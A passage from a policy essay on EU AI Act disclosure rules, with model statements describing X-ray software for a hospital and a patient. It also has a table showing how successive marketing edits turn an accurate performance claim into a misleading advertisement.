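| Higher requirements | Exceed the requirements | Adopt common specifications where the Act allows, or require notified bodies for more uses | Requirements on matters the Act does not cover |

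The Commission can also add to the contents of the EU declaration of conformity, but only elements that "become necessary in light of technical progress". The declaration does not have to include the intended purpose. Technical progress might justify requiring the declaration to identify the underlying language model, but probably not requiring it to state the intended purpose.

Many AI systems can carry a digital CE marking, which people may reach through a machine-readable code. The Commission could issue guidance recommending that the code also link to the register entry. This would cost providers very little, and the guidance could appear before the first high-risk duties start in December 2027.

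### Statements for a hospital and a patient

Suppose the maker of the X-ray software first sells version 2.1 in the EU in September 2028, after a notified body has assessed it under the AI Act and medical-device law. The laboratory results are the same as before, including the supposed difference between large and small collapsed lungs. The statement for a hospital could read:

> Version 2.1 looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults and is intended for use only where a radiologist also reads every image. An independent laboratory ran it on 2,000 archived X-rays. The software found 900 of 1,000 collapsed lungs (760 of 800 large ones and 140 of 200 small ones) and wrongly flagged 100 of the 1,000 other images. A notified body audited our quality system and reviewed this result and our other documents, but did not run the software. Nobody has tested the software on children or in a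 working hospital, or shown that patients recover better where doctors use it. If 2 in 100 of your patients have a collapsed lung, about one flag in six should be right. If 20 in 100 do, about seven in ten should be. The certificate expires on 31 August 2031, or sooner if we change the software beyond the limits in the instructions. You should check the software on images from your own X-ray machines before relying on these figures, and again when you replace the machines.

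A patient needs less. The first hospital, where 2 in 100 patients have a collapsed lung, could write:

> We use a computer program to help look for a collapsed lung on your X-ray. A radiologist also reads your X-ray, whether or not the program finds anything. In a laboratory test, the program found 9 out of 10 collapsed lungs. The radiologist may spot one that it misses. At this hospital, about 5 out of 6 of its warnings are false alarms, so a warning does not mean that you have a collapsed lung. The program does not look for any other illness. An independent organisation checked the maker's documents but did not try the program itself. You can ask us for more information.

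The patient's version omits the version number and expiry date because only the hospital can act on them. It also omits the CE marking because some patients Yoo and colleagues interviewed stopped thinking about a product once they learned that a regulator had cleared it. The statement mentions the radiologist because one of those patients wanted to know what happened in the cases a product got wrong. Nobody has tested this wording on patients, and a hospital should do so before printing it.

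### The same software in an advertisement

A marketing department could turn the hospital's statement into a much broader claim through six small edits.

| Step | Wording | What the edit widens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "Version 2.1 found 90% of collapsed lungs in a laboratory test on archived X-rays of adults. Use it alongside a radiologist. Certificate valid until 31 August 2031." | Nothing |
| 1 | "Our software found 90% of collapsed lungs in a laboratory test on archived X-rays of adults. Use it alongside a radiologist." | Object and version, and time: the version number and date are gone |
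| 2 | "Our software finds 90% of collapsed lungs. Use it alongside a radiologist." | Strength of evidence: one test result becomes a general rate. Intended use: the limit to adults is gone |
| 3 | "Our software finds 90% of collapsed lungs, so your radiologists can skip the clear scans." | Intended use: nobody reads the unflagged images |
| 4 | "Our software reads chest X-rays with 90% accuracy, so your radiologists can skip the clear scans." | Property: collapsed lungs become everything on the X-ray |
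| 5 | "EU-approved AI reads chest X-rays with 90% accuracy, so your radiologists can skip the clear scans." | Strength of evidence: a notified body's review of documents becomes approval by the EU |
| 6 | "EU-approved AI. Safe for every patient." | Property and intended use: no limit remains |

Authorities can act most easily on the later edits. Advertising the software as a replacement for a radiologist's reading gives it a new intended purpose, which needs a new assessment, and probably breaches Article 7 of the medical-device regulation. Calling it "EU-approved" would be unlawful on a poster for consumers and misleading in a brochure for hospitals. Few authorities would pursue the first edit, because it is still literally true.

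The third edit could do the most direct harm, because if a hospital acted on it, nobody would catch the collapsed lungs that the software misses.
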